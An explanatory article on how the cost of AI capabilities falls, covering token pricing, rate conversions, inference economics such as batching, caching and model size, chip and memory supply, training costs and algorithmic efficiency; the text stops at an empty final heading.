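# How the cost of AI capabilities falls, and which capabilities become cheap enough to spread

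## What the cost of an AI capability means

The cost of an AI capability is the money it takes to get an AI system to perform a task to a stated standard, such as translating a contract accurately or answering three quarters of the questions in a hard science exam. On most measures, this cost has fallen several-fold a year since companies began selling access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Over the same period, developers have spent more each year building their newest systems. Both trends affect who can use a capability and when. A capability that only a few large firms can afford at first may cost pennies a couple of years later.

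Estimates of how fast the cost of an AI capability falls range from about 40% a year to more than tenfold a year. Some of that disagreement is real, but some arises because researchers measure different things or report their results in units that are hard to compare at a glance.

### Models, tokens and benchmarks

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers. CFG's *Beyond the binary* explains that these numbers set how the model prioritises different parts of its input. Training is the computation that produces the parameters. In outline, the developer runs the model on a huge body of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, repeating these steps many times.

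The developer pays for training once per model. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, and somebody pays for it at every use. If training cost $100 million and the model answered ten billion questions, training would add one cent to the cost of each answer. That amount would fall as the model answered more questions, while the inference cost per answer would stay roughly the same.

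Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Four tokens make about three English words, according to Our World in Data, so a page of 750 words is about 1,000 tokens. Providers bill by the token, usually with one price for input and a higher one for output. Many recent models also generate reasoning tokens to work through a problem before answering. Providers usually bill these as output, so a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question can cost as much as several pages of text.

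A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that lets researchers compare models. Work on prices often uses GPQA Diamond, a selection of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology from a larger set called GPQA. According to the summary of the original GPQA paper, which Belshaw reproduces on his blog, experts in the relevant field answered 65% of GPQA questions correctly, and people from outside it 34%. GPT-4, then one of the best models, scored 39%, and random guessing would yield 25%.

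A capability level is a fixed standard of performance, usually a score on a named benchmark, such as 75% on GPQA Diamond. The same model can reach several levels, because many models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how long they work before answering. When OpenAI released o3-mini, it reported that on competition mathematics the model at low effort roughly matched the older o1-mini, and at medium effort roughly matched the stronger o1. Anyone quoting the price of a capability level therefore has to give both the model and the setting. A score also measures useful work only indirectly, since a model that does well on a science exam may still be poor at bookkeeping.

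A frontier model is among the most capable available at a given date, so every frontier model eventually loses that status. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and competing firms can sell inference on it at different prices.

### Four quantities that people call the cost

In news reports, the "cost of AI" may mean any of four quantities, which can change at different rates and even in opposite directions.

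The provider's cost is what a company spends on chips, electricity, buildings and engineers to run its model. Investors need this figure to judge whether the company can keep selling at its current prices, but companies seldom publish it in full.

The list price is what the provider posts per million tokens, before discounts. It is the right figure for someone who has chosen a model and wants to know what a given volume of text will cost. A price cut in the summer of 2026 shows how far it can drift from the provider's own cost. OpenAI launched a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on July 9 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three weeks later, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) announced an 80% cut, to $0.20 and $1.20, and credited gains in efficiency. One large part of that work, a rewrite of the low-level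 code that runs the model, cut serving costs by 20%, according to an OpenAI passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. OpenAI may also have found other savings or accepted a thinner margin on Luna, but nobody outside the company can tell which from the list price.

Some buyers pay less than the list price. Zhu (2026) notes in *The Price of Intelligence*, a study of about 21,000 posted prices, that large customers negotiate undisclosed discounts. Providers also charge less for work that can wait and for input that the model has recently processed and stored. On GPT-5.6, the discount for stored input is 90%.

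The cost per task is the price per token multiplied by the tokens that one task uses up. Hazy Research's *Cost Tracking*, the documentation for a Stanford laboratory's measurement software, gives the formula:

cost per task = (input tokens ÷ 1,000,000) × input price + (output tokens ÷ 1,000,000) × output price

A business deciding whether to hand a job to a model needs this number, and the list price is a poor guide to it. In a small test, *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, Willison had several OpenAI models produce a drawing at each reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra, priced at $50 per million output tokens, used 1,906 output tokens at low effort and 12,638 at maximum effort, so the cost of the drawing rose from 9.55 cents to 63.21 cents at the same list price. GPT-5.6 Terra has an output price of only $15 per million tokens, yet its drawing at maximum effort cost 32.09 cents,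 compared with 12.82 cents for Astra's at medium effort. These are single drawings of unequal quality, so they do not rank the models, but they show that cost estimates based on token price alone can be off by a factor of several. The formula also covers only one attempt, and a buyer who needs three attempts to get a usable result pays for all three.

The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given capability level at a given date. It is the right measure of how fast AI is getting cheaper because it holds capability constant while letting the buyer switch models. It can fall even if no provider changes a list price, since a new, cheaper model may reach the same capability level. Researchers still have to choose what to price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work at the research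 organisation Epoch AI, look for the cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score and count the cost per question. Zhu relates the list price per token to a capability scale built from many benchmarks, and so covers the whole range of models on sale, while Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest. The two approaches can give very different rates even when both are correct.

### How AI gets cheaper and more expensive at once

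Suppose the best model of 2024 scores 50 on some test and costs $10 per task. Two years later, a small model scores 50 for ten cents, and the new best model scores 90 for $40. The price of a score of 50 has fallen 100-fold, while the price of the best available score has quadrupled. Whether "AI" has become cheaper depends on which of these the word refers to.

The real market has behaved much like this. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* connects the two trends to reasoning models, which tend to do better the more money a user spends on running them. The best results therefore come from long, expensive runs, even as the price of any result already achieved falls. When OpenAI cut its prices in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* noted that the faster version of the company's most capable model was becoming more expensive. GPT-6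 Astra lists at $10 for input and $50 for output, compared with $5 and $30 for the most expensive GPT-5.6 model. Training costs at the frontier are also rising, by a factor of 3.5 each year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

Average prices hide how quickly a given capability becomes cheaper. In Zhu's data, the average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, while the price at constant capability fell by about 40% a year. Buyers were paying slightly more per token for much better models. A firm whose needs stay the same, such as a retailer sorting customer emails, can cut its cost per email by moving to cheaper models as they appear. A laboratory that always wants the strongest model doesn't get these savings, although Epoch AI suggests that the high cost of reaching any particular capability may be short-lived, because it falls so quickly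 afterwards.

### Converting between rates

Sources report how fast prices fall per quarter or per year, or as a multiple, a logarithm or a halving time. The easiest way to compare these figures is to convert each one to the fraction of the price that remains after one year.

If a price falls by 47% each quarter, each fall applies to the price that remains from the quarter before. After a year, 0.53⁴, or about 0.079, of the original price is left, which is a fall of 92%. Dividing 1 by 0.079 gives 12.7, which Epoch AI rounds to "13-fold a year". Similarly, a fall of 71% a year leaves 0.29 of the price, and 1 divided by 0.29 is about 3.4-fold.

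Economists often prefer natural logarithms because changes in logs can be added across periods. If a price falls at a log rate of *r* a year, a fraction *e*^(−*r*) of it remains after one year, where *e* is about 2.718. Zhu's main estimate is a log rate of 0.51, which leaves 0.60 of the price, a fall of 40% a year rather than 51%. The difference is small at low rates, so a log rate of 0.07 is very nearly a 7% fall. But a 13-fold annual fall is a log rate of about 2.6, and reading that as 260% makes no sense because a price can't fall by more than 100%.

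The time a price takes to halve, in years, is 0.693 divided by the log rate. Some sources also count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI's dashboard gives the growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter in three equivalent forms: 2.5 times a year, a doubling every nine months, and 0.40 orders of magnitude a year.

| Rate as stated | Price left after a year | Fall per year | Multiple per year | Time to halve |
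|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log rate of 0.51 a year | 60% | 40% | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| 71% a year | 29% | 71% | 3.4-fold | 6.7 months |
| 47% a quarter | 7.9% | 92% | 12.7-fold | 3.3 months |
| 725-fold in 18 months | 1.2% | 98.8% | 81-fold | 1.9 months |

Percentage falls in price become hard to compare as they approach 100%. Annual falls of 92% and 98.8% look similar, but after the second, the buyer pays less than a sixth of what they would pay after the first.

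### The price of 75% on GPQA Diamond

The last row of the table comes from Epoch AI's most widely repeated example. Roodman and Bye estimate that a model OpenAI released on January 31, 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question. They put the fall at 725-fold, though the rounded prices give 750. Because the fall compounds, the annual rate is 725 raised to the power of 1/1.5, or roughly 80-fold a year, rather than 725 divided by 1.5.

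It is unclear which model is the starting point. Roodman and Bye call it o3, as do the economist Alex Tabarrok's *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) and TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). But Epoch AI's own table dates o3 to April 16, 2025, while Artificial Analysis lists January 31 as the release date of o3-mini, a smaller model. The starting date therefore suggests o3-mini, but the cost fits that model less well. At o3-mini's list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, 30 cents buys about 68,000 tokens, which is a lot of reasoning for one multiple-choice question. The answer affects the rate of decline. If the starting point is o3 in April, the cost fell by the same amount in a little over 15 months, or roughly 170-fold a year.

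The end point also depends heavily on which price is used. At Luna's launch price, $0.0004 would buy fewer than 70 output tokens, even ignoring the cost of reading the question. At the price after the July 30 cut, it would buy about 330. The $0.0004 figure is probably based on the later price, in which case that one price cut contributed a factor of five to the 725.

One pair of models isn't enough to establish a trend. The rate depends heavily on the two dates and on the score the analyst picks. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given level, so a comparison that begins near that moment measures the fastest part of the decline. The full Epoch AI report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), estimates that prices fell 13-fold a year over five benchmarks and about three years, which is about a sixth of the rate in the example.

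## What it costs to run a model

A provider pays for chips by the hour and sells tokens by the million, so each token costs the provider the price of the chip time it uses. That time depends on how much computation the token needs and how fast the chip can do it.

To generate a token, a model passes numbers through its parameters. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs about two operations per parameter. Only the active parameters count, meaning those the model uses for that particular token, and in some designs they are a small part of the whole. The rule leaves out the work of relating each token to the text before it, which is minor for short texts but grows with length. The cost is then:

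cost per token = (2 × active parameters) ÷ (chip speed × utilisation) × (price per hour ÷ 3,600)

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's advertised speed that the software achieves. Dividing by 3,600 converts an hourly price into a price per second.

In an illustrative example, a model with 40 billion active parameters runs on a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. The chip resembles the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Each token needs 80 billion operations. At 30% utilisation, the chip does 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, enough for 3,750 tokens a second or 13.5 million an hour. At $3 an hour, a million tokens cost about $0.22.

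The chip accounts for only part of the $3. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 in 2025 at $26,000, which comes to 74 cents an hour over four years of continuous use. The rest of the rent has to cover the server around the chip, the network, the building, electricity, staff, the hours when nobody rents the chip, and the owner's profit. A company selling tokens also pays for idle hours, so if its customers keep the chip busy only half the time, each token costs twice as much as it would at full use. The company then adds its margin to get the list price.

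### Memory bandwidth and batching

The $0.22 figure is right only if arithmetic is the bottleneck, and often it isn't. The parameters sit in memory, and the chip has to move them to its arithmetic circuits every time it generates a token. If each parameter takes up one byte, 40 billion of them fill 40 gigabytes (GB). The chip in the example can read 3,300 GB a second from its memory, a rate called its memory bandwidth. Reading 40 GB therefore takes about 12 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 83 tokens a second. That is about 297,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of roughly $10 per million, or 45 times the first figure. The arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.3 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle about 98% of the time.

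Providers close most of this gap by batching, which means serving many users together. The chip reads the parameters once and uses them to generate one token for every user in the batch. When memory is the bottleneck, the cost is:

cost per token = (gigabytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) × (price per hour ÷ 3,600) ÷ users in the batch

Whichever of the two formulas gives the higher cost is the one that applies.

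| Users in the batch | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 83 | $10.10 |
| 10 | 83 | 825 | $1.01 |
| 45 | 83 | 3,710 | $0.22 |
| 90 | 42 | 3,750 | $0.22 |

Up to about 45 users, each extra user adds almost no cost and doesn't slow anyone's answer. Beyond that, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and adding users only slows everyone's answers.

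Batching also helps explain why input tokens are usually cheaper than output tokens. A user's whole input exists before the model starts, so the chip can process many input tokens in parallel, and one long document can keep the circuits as busy as a batch of users would. The model has to generate output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

In practice, adding users slows everyone down well before the batch reaches 45. For each conversation, the model stores intermediate results from earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The chip has to read this cache for every new token, and most of it can't be shared between users. Suppose the chip has 80 GB of memory and each cache takes up 2 GB. The 40 GB of parameters leave room for 20 conversations. With all 20 running, the chip has to read 80 GB to generate one token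 for each user. That takes 24 milliseconds, so each user gets 41 tokens a second, at a cost of about $1 per million tokens. Longer conversations have larger caches, so fewer of them fit.

Measurements on real systems show the same trade-off between speed and cost. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results that MLCommons, an industry body that tests AI hardware, published in November 2026 for Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 a second, but each user got only 32, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. If the hardware costs the same per hour in both cases, each token costs about a sixtieth as much with 1,536 requests as with five.

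A cost per token therefore means little unless the speed is also known. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which Amazon's Trainium3 chip gave up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but the Nvidia system began its answers sooner. Nexithon Technologies suggests that buyers compare goodput, the number of requests a system completes per second within set time limits. Goodput can fall while total output rises, because an overloaded system keeps producing tokens that arrive too late.

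*Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* argues that batching favours large providers. A company with thousands of simultaneous users can keep its batches full. A clinic that runs an open-weight model on its own machine for a few doctors pays closer to the $10 figure, even though the model is free to download.

The batch needed to fill a chip has also grown. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study, found that chips' computing speed doubled every 2.3 years and their memory bandwidth only every 4.1 years. Over ten years at those rates, computing speed rises about 20-fold and bandwidth about 5-fold, so filling a chip takes roughly four times as many users. According to one commenter on the economies-of-scale piece, bandwidth lags because arithmetic circuits fill the area of a flat chip, while data has to cross its edge. By this reasoning,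 doubling the length of each side quadruples the circuits but only doubles the room for connections.

### Better chips

A new chip changes speed, memory bandwidth and price per hour at once. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar of AI chip spending has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful.

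These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets and the purchase prices of chips alone, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of a token. Epoch AI also multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long shows no gain, even though it may serve a language model twice as fast.

Better chips account for only part of the fall in prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) studies open-weight models because competition should keep their prices near the cost of running them. Among the open-weight models that were cheapest for their performance, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To separate out the effect of hardware, the paper uses a 2024 Epoch AI analysis, which found that chip performance per dollar rises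 about 30% a year. The paper treats this as a 30% fall in cost, which is 1.43-fold, and this leaves 3.2-fold a year for everything other than hardware. A 30% rise in performance per dollar is actually a 1.3-fold fall in cost, which would leave 3.5-fold. Using the newer figure of 1.49-fold would leave 3.1-fold.

The choice of hardware figure matters much less than the uncertainty in the price trend, whose 90% interval runs from 2.2-fold to 9.6-fold. Software and model design contribute far more than chips at the central estimate, and about as much as chips at the bottom of the interval.

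A mid-range chip can serve some models more cheaply than a more expensive one. In guidance from Amazon's cloud business that Nexithon Technologies reproduces, the H100 has 3.5 times the output of Nvidia's small L4 chip at 3 times the cost, while the mid-range L40S has 2.5 times the output at 1.7 times the cost. The L40S therefore gives more output per dollar than the H100 for models that fit in its memory, but large models need the memory of the more expensive chips.

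### Getting more tokens from the same chip

Many savings come from using existing hardware better. Companies rarely publish their efficiency figures, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues noted in an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, so most public measurements cover whole systems rather than single techniques. The largest claims usually come from companies with a commercial interest in them.

**Better serving software** raises utilisation. For example, OpenAI cut serving costs by 20% by rewriting its low-level code. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's own code-optimising system achieved three times the peak output of vLLM, a widely used free serving program, when both served an open-weight DeepSeek model on Nvidia B200 chips. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a provider whose software is already good has less to gain.

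Scheduling also affects cost. A provider can process input and generate output on the same chips or on separate ones. Sharing chips tends to work best when users need the first token quickly, and separate chips work best when later tokens must come fast. Nexithon Technologies describes a research system, TaiChi, that aims to deliver both the first token and later tokens quickly. It achieved up to 40% more goodput (the rate of requests served within latency targets) than the best system of either kind.

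**Lower-precision numbers** take up fewer bits. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight halves the gigabytes the chip has to read. In the single-user example, that doubles the speed to about 165 tokens a second and halves the cost to about $5 per million tokens. If the chip has circuits for four-bit arithmetic, its computing speed rises too. Epoch AI estimated, from limited data, that 16-bit arithmetic on specialised circuits ran about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The industry has since moved to much lower precision, and the comparison of Trainium3 with the GB300 used four-bit numbers. But four bits can represent only 16 different values, and two bits only four. The number of bits can't be halved many more times, because rounding errors eventually make the model's answers worse.

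**Caching repeated input** reduces the number of tokens the chip has to process. It matters most for AI agents, systems that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a code editor or a web browser. At each step, an agent usually sends the model the whole history of the task again, with a little added at the end. If the provider has kept the KV cache from the previous step, it only has to process the new part. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark of chips on coding agents, reports that over 95% of the input can come from the cache. At that rate, a step with 100,000 input tokens leaves fewer than 5,000 to process.

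The savings last only as long as the provider keeps the cache, and caches fill memory quickly. WEKA, a data storage company, and the cloud provider Nebius tested this on a server with eight Nvidia chips handling 512 coding sessions at once, according to Nexithon Technologies. When the server could keep caches only in the chips' own memory, 60% of its input processing was repeated work. Adding a shared store of cheaper flash memory raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold and increased the share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%. WEKA sells such storage, and the test used a workload that suits it, so other buyers would probably gain less. Someone asking a single short question gains almost nothing from caching.

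**Speculative decoding** lets the chip produce several tokens each time it reads the large model's parameters. A small, fast model first drafts the next few tokens. The large model then checks the whole draft in parallel, much as it processes input, keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, and adds one of its own. Suppose the draft is four tokens long and each token has an 80% chance of passing if those before it passed. Each check then yields an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴, or about 3.4 tokens. For the single user in the example, the cost would fall from $10 to about $3 per million tokens, plus the cost of running the small model. The standard method of checking doesn't reduce output quality.

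But speculative decoding relies on idle circuits. The chip does the arithmetic for five tokens to produce 3.4, or about 50% more arithmetic per token. With one user, the extra arithmetic costs nothing because the circuits would otherwise be idle. With a full batch, arithmetic is the bottleneck, so speculative decoding makes tokens more expensive. It also works poorly on text that the small model can't predict.

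### Making the model smaller

The remaining methods reduce the number of active parameters needed for a given level of capability. Gundlach and colleagues call this number the most important factor in the price of serving a model, because arithmetic and memory traffic both grow in proportion to it.

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A model with 400 billion parameters might use 40 billion for any one token, which cuts the arithmetic by 90% compared with a dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token. But all 400 billion still have to be in memory, and at one byte each they would fill five 80 GB chips, leaving no room for users' conversations. Batching also becomes less effective, because tokens from different users go to different experts and the chips have to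 read most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model therefore needs larger batches than a dense model to reach its lowest cost.

Among open-weight models up to November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models were usually the cheapest way to reach high scores on GPQA Diamond, while dense models were cheaper at the lowest scores. The best dense models stopped improving at around 60% correct. The researchers suggest that each expert within a model may need some minimum size to be useful, which would rule out the design for very small models. They also note that the mixture-of-experts models in the sample are often newer, so some of the advantage may come from better data or training.

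Developers can also use a smaller model if they train it on more text, which within limits lets it match a larger one. Training then costs more, but every later use costs less. Suppose an extra $10 million of training would let a 20-billion-parameter model match the 40-billion-parameter one. With full batches, the smaller model would save $0.11 per million tokens, so the extra training would pay for itself after about 90 trillion tokens. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can reach that total, but one with a few business customers probably can't. Each further reduction in size takes more additional text than the last, and small models tend to store fewer facts however long the training lasts.

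Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the simplest version, the developer has the teacher answer many questions and trains the student to produce the same answers. The student can also be trained to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Ordinary text shows only one continuation of "The capital of Australia is", but the teacher's probabilities also show which others are plausible, so the student learns more from each example. If the teacher is a reasoning model, the student can also train on its working, which shows how to solve a problem as well as the answer.

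Distillation needs a strong teacher, so it can make an existing capability cheaper but can't easily produce a new one. The student tends to do best on the kinds of task in its training examples and may fall well short of the teacher on other tasks. Developers normally use their own large models as teachers, although some have used a rival's.

It is hard to measure how much each of these methods has saved, because developers often combine distillation, longer training and a mixture-of-experts design in one model. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the fewest active parameters that open-weight models needed to reach given scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and found very different trends at high and low scores. Data of this kind can't separate the effect of each method.

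### Capacity for agent workloads

Memory is often the bottleneck, so the total computing speed of the world's chips is a poor measure of how many tokens they can serve. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. Later that month, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity for agent workloads had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips. Their ratio shows that each unit of raw computing capacity could do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

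Individual chips differ even more. According to Nexithon Technologies, Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 can do about 25 times as much agent work as an H100, even though it performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second.

The example with 2 GB caches helps explain this. If that chip had twice the memory and bandwidth but the same computing speed, it would have 120 GB free after the parameters instead of 40, so it could serve 60 conversations instead of 20. It would read twice as much data at twice the rate, so each user would still get 41 tokens a second, and total output would triple.

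Connections between chips help for the same reason. A 400 GB model takes up 50 GB on each chip if the provider spreads it over eight chips, but less than 6 GB on each over 72, leaving the rest of the memory free for conversations. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although the two use the same silicon.

These are modelled figures for one kind of work, and the advantage would be smaller for short questions with small caches. They also measure capacity, and a GB300 costs more than an H100, so the cost of an agent's tokens fell by less than 25-fold between the two.

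### Energy and memory supply

Electricity is a small part of the cost of a token. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports an estimate that the AI chips sold by then needed over 10 gigawatts of power. Divided among 15 million H100 equivalents, that is roughly 670 watts each. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one costs about 7 cents an hour, or a little over 2% of the $3 hourly rent. Even if cooling and other equipment doubled that figure, a large rise in electricity prices would barely change the cost per token.

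Power matters more as a limit on how many chips a provider can run. A data centre with a 100-megawatt grid connection can't draw more than that at any price, so its output depends on how many tokens it produces per megawatt. Chip makers now advertise this figure. Nvidia's Koparkar (2026) reports in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that the Vera Rubin NVL72 delivers up to 30 times the output per megawatt of the GB300 system on agent workloads, at up to 35 times lower cost per token. Nvidia ran the measurements itself, and "up to" refers to the most favourable operating point, so a typical data centre will gain less.

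Memory is harder to get. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips with very wide data connections. It costs much more to make than the memory in ordinary computers, but SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* notes that all the leading AI chips use it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's supply by value in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip components explorer* traces the shortage to that year, when American designers began making more chips with large memories. Their demand exceeded the supply that US export controls had kept from Chinese buyers.

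The total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has still grown 4.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, but demand grew faster, and memory prices jumped in early 2026. The shortage extends to ordinary memory. Alderson reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025.

Alderson argues in *The coming AI compute crunch* that the shortage affects agents more than most other uses, because the caching that makes them affordable needs a lot of memory. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. Chip rental prices rose in 2026, offsetting some of the savings from better chips and software.

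## What it costs to train a model

Developers train models on the same kinds of chip that serve users, so the price of a chip-hour affects both costs. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, compared with two for inference, because the software also has to work out how each parameter should change. The cost of a single run is therefore:

cost of a run = (6 × active parameters × training tokens) ÷ (chip speed × utilisation) × (price per hour ÷ 3,600)

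The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. According to the company's technical report, training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

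### What the price of a final run leaves out

DeepSeek stated in its technical report that its $5.6 million figure for training DeepSeek-V3 excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, training methods and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, and it is based on an assumed rental price for chips instead of what DeepSeek actually spent on them. Many news reports still treated it as the cost of developing the model.

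These omitted costs can easily exceed the cost of the final run. Suppose a developer tries 200 ideas before a $5.6 million run, and each trial uses 1% as much computation as the run. The trials cost $11.2 million. The developer doesn't adopt most of the ideas, but has to pay for the trials to find out which ones work. If a team of 100 people also works on the model for a year at $300,000 each, salaries add $30 million. The model then costs about $47 million to develop, more than eight times the cost of the final run.

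Estimates for real models also show large costs beyond chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the development costs of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and attributes 29% to 49% to research staff, 47% to 67% to computing hardware and only 2% to 6% to energy. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that less than half of it went to the final training runs of the models it released.

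A company that copies a published method can skip most of the failed experiments, so its total cost can be much closer to the cost of the final run.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers can also look for training methods that need fewer operations. Researchers measure the saving with the curve that relates computation to prediction error. They usually measure error by the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 0.25 has a loss of 1.39.

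As computation grows, the loss falls along a curve of roughly this form:

loss = floor + *a* × computation^(−*b*)

The floor is the error that remains no matter how long training lasts, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The values of *a* and *b* depend on the training method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured a *b* of 0.093 for small models of a modern design. At that value, using ten times the computation removes only about 19% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes about 1,700 times the computation.

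A better method has a lower curve of loss against computation, so it reaches the same loss with less computation. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a method needs to reach a given loss, with hardware held constant. If the old method needs 10²² operations to reach some loss and the new one needs 2 × 10²¹, algorithmic efficiency has risen fivefold.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard historical estimate. It uses results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how the computation needed for a given performance changed over time. The computation needed halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year that is often rounded to threefold. The 95% interval is wide, from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from about sixfold down to 1.8-fold a year. Over the whole period, the computation needed fell about 22,000-fold.

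That total may be too high. Models with better methods also tended to use more computation, so the two effects are hard to separate in historical data. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for this could cut the estimate about tenfold.

### Which innovations produced the gains

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular innovations. They started with a small transformer, the design behind most current language models. They then replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimiser (the procedure for adjusting the parameters) and the way the model represents word order.

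Most of the components improved efficiency less than twofold, and their benefits overlapped. The separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older design called an LSTM, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the researchers measured only a 7.9-fold gain when they combined the changes in one model.

Some innovations were hard to test at this scale, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. They used gains of about twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, up to threefold for better data, and about 1.6-fold for better tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. With the measured gains included, the combined gain is about 76-fold, only about 1/290 of the historical estimate.

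The researchers then tested whether some gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what it has read, while a transformer can refer back to each earlier token directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a relatively high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

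The two curves have different slopes, so the gap between them widens as computation grows. By contrast, the curve for a transformer without the main improvements made after 2017 has almost the same slope as the curve for a modern one. Those improvements therefore save about the same proportion of computation at any scale the team tested.

Another gain that grows with scale came from balancing model size and training data better. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to use most of any extra computation to make models larger. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. The two approaches give similar results for small runs, but the older one wastes more and more computation as runs get larger.

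Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, the better balance of model size and data for 3.7-fold, and everything else for about 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year over eleven years. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 2.5-fold a year over the same period, so the two estimates are closer as annual rates than as totals.

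The 352-fold figure is the weakest part of this account. It comes from extending curves fitted to very small models out to runs roughly a million times larger than those at the start of the fitted range, so a small error in either slope would change it a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, while few have tried to scale LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The evidence that the gain grows with scale is stronger than the evidence for its eventual size, because the 7.9-fold and 29-fold gains were measured directly.

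### What small developers gain

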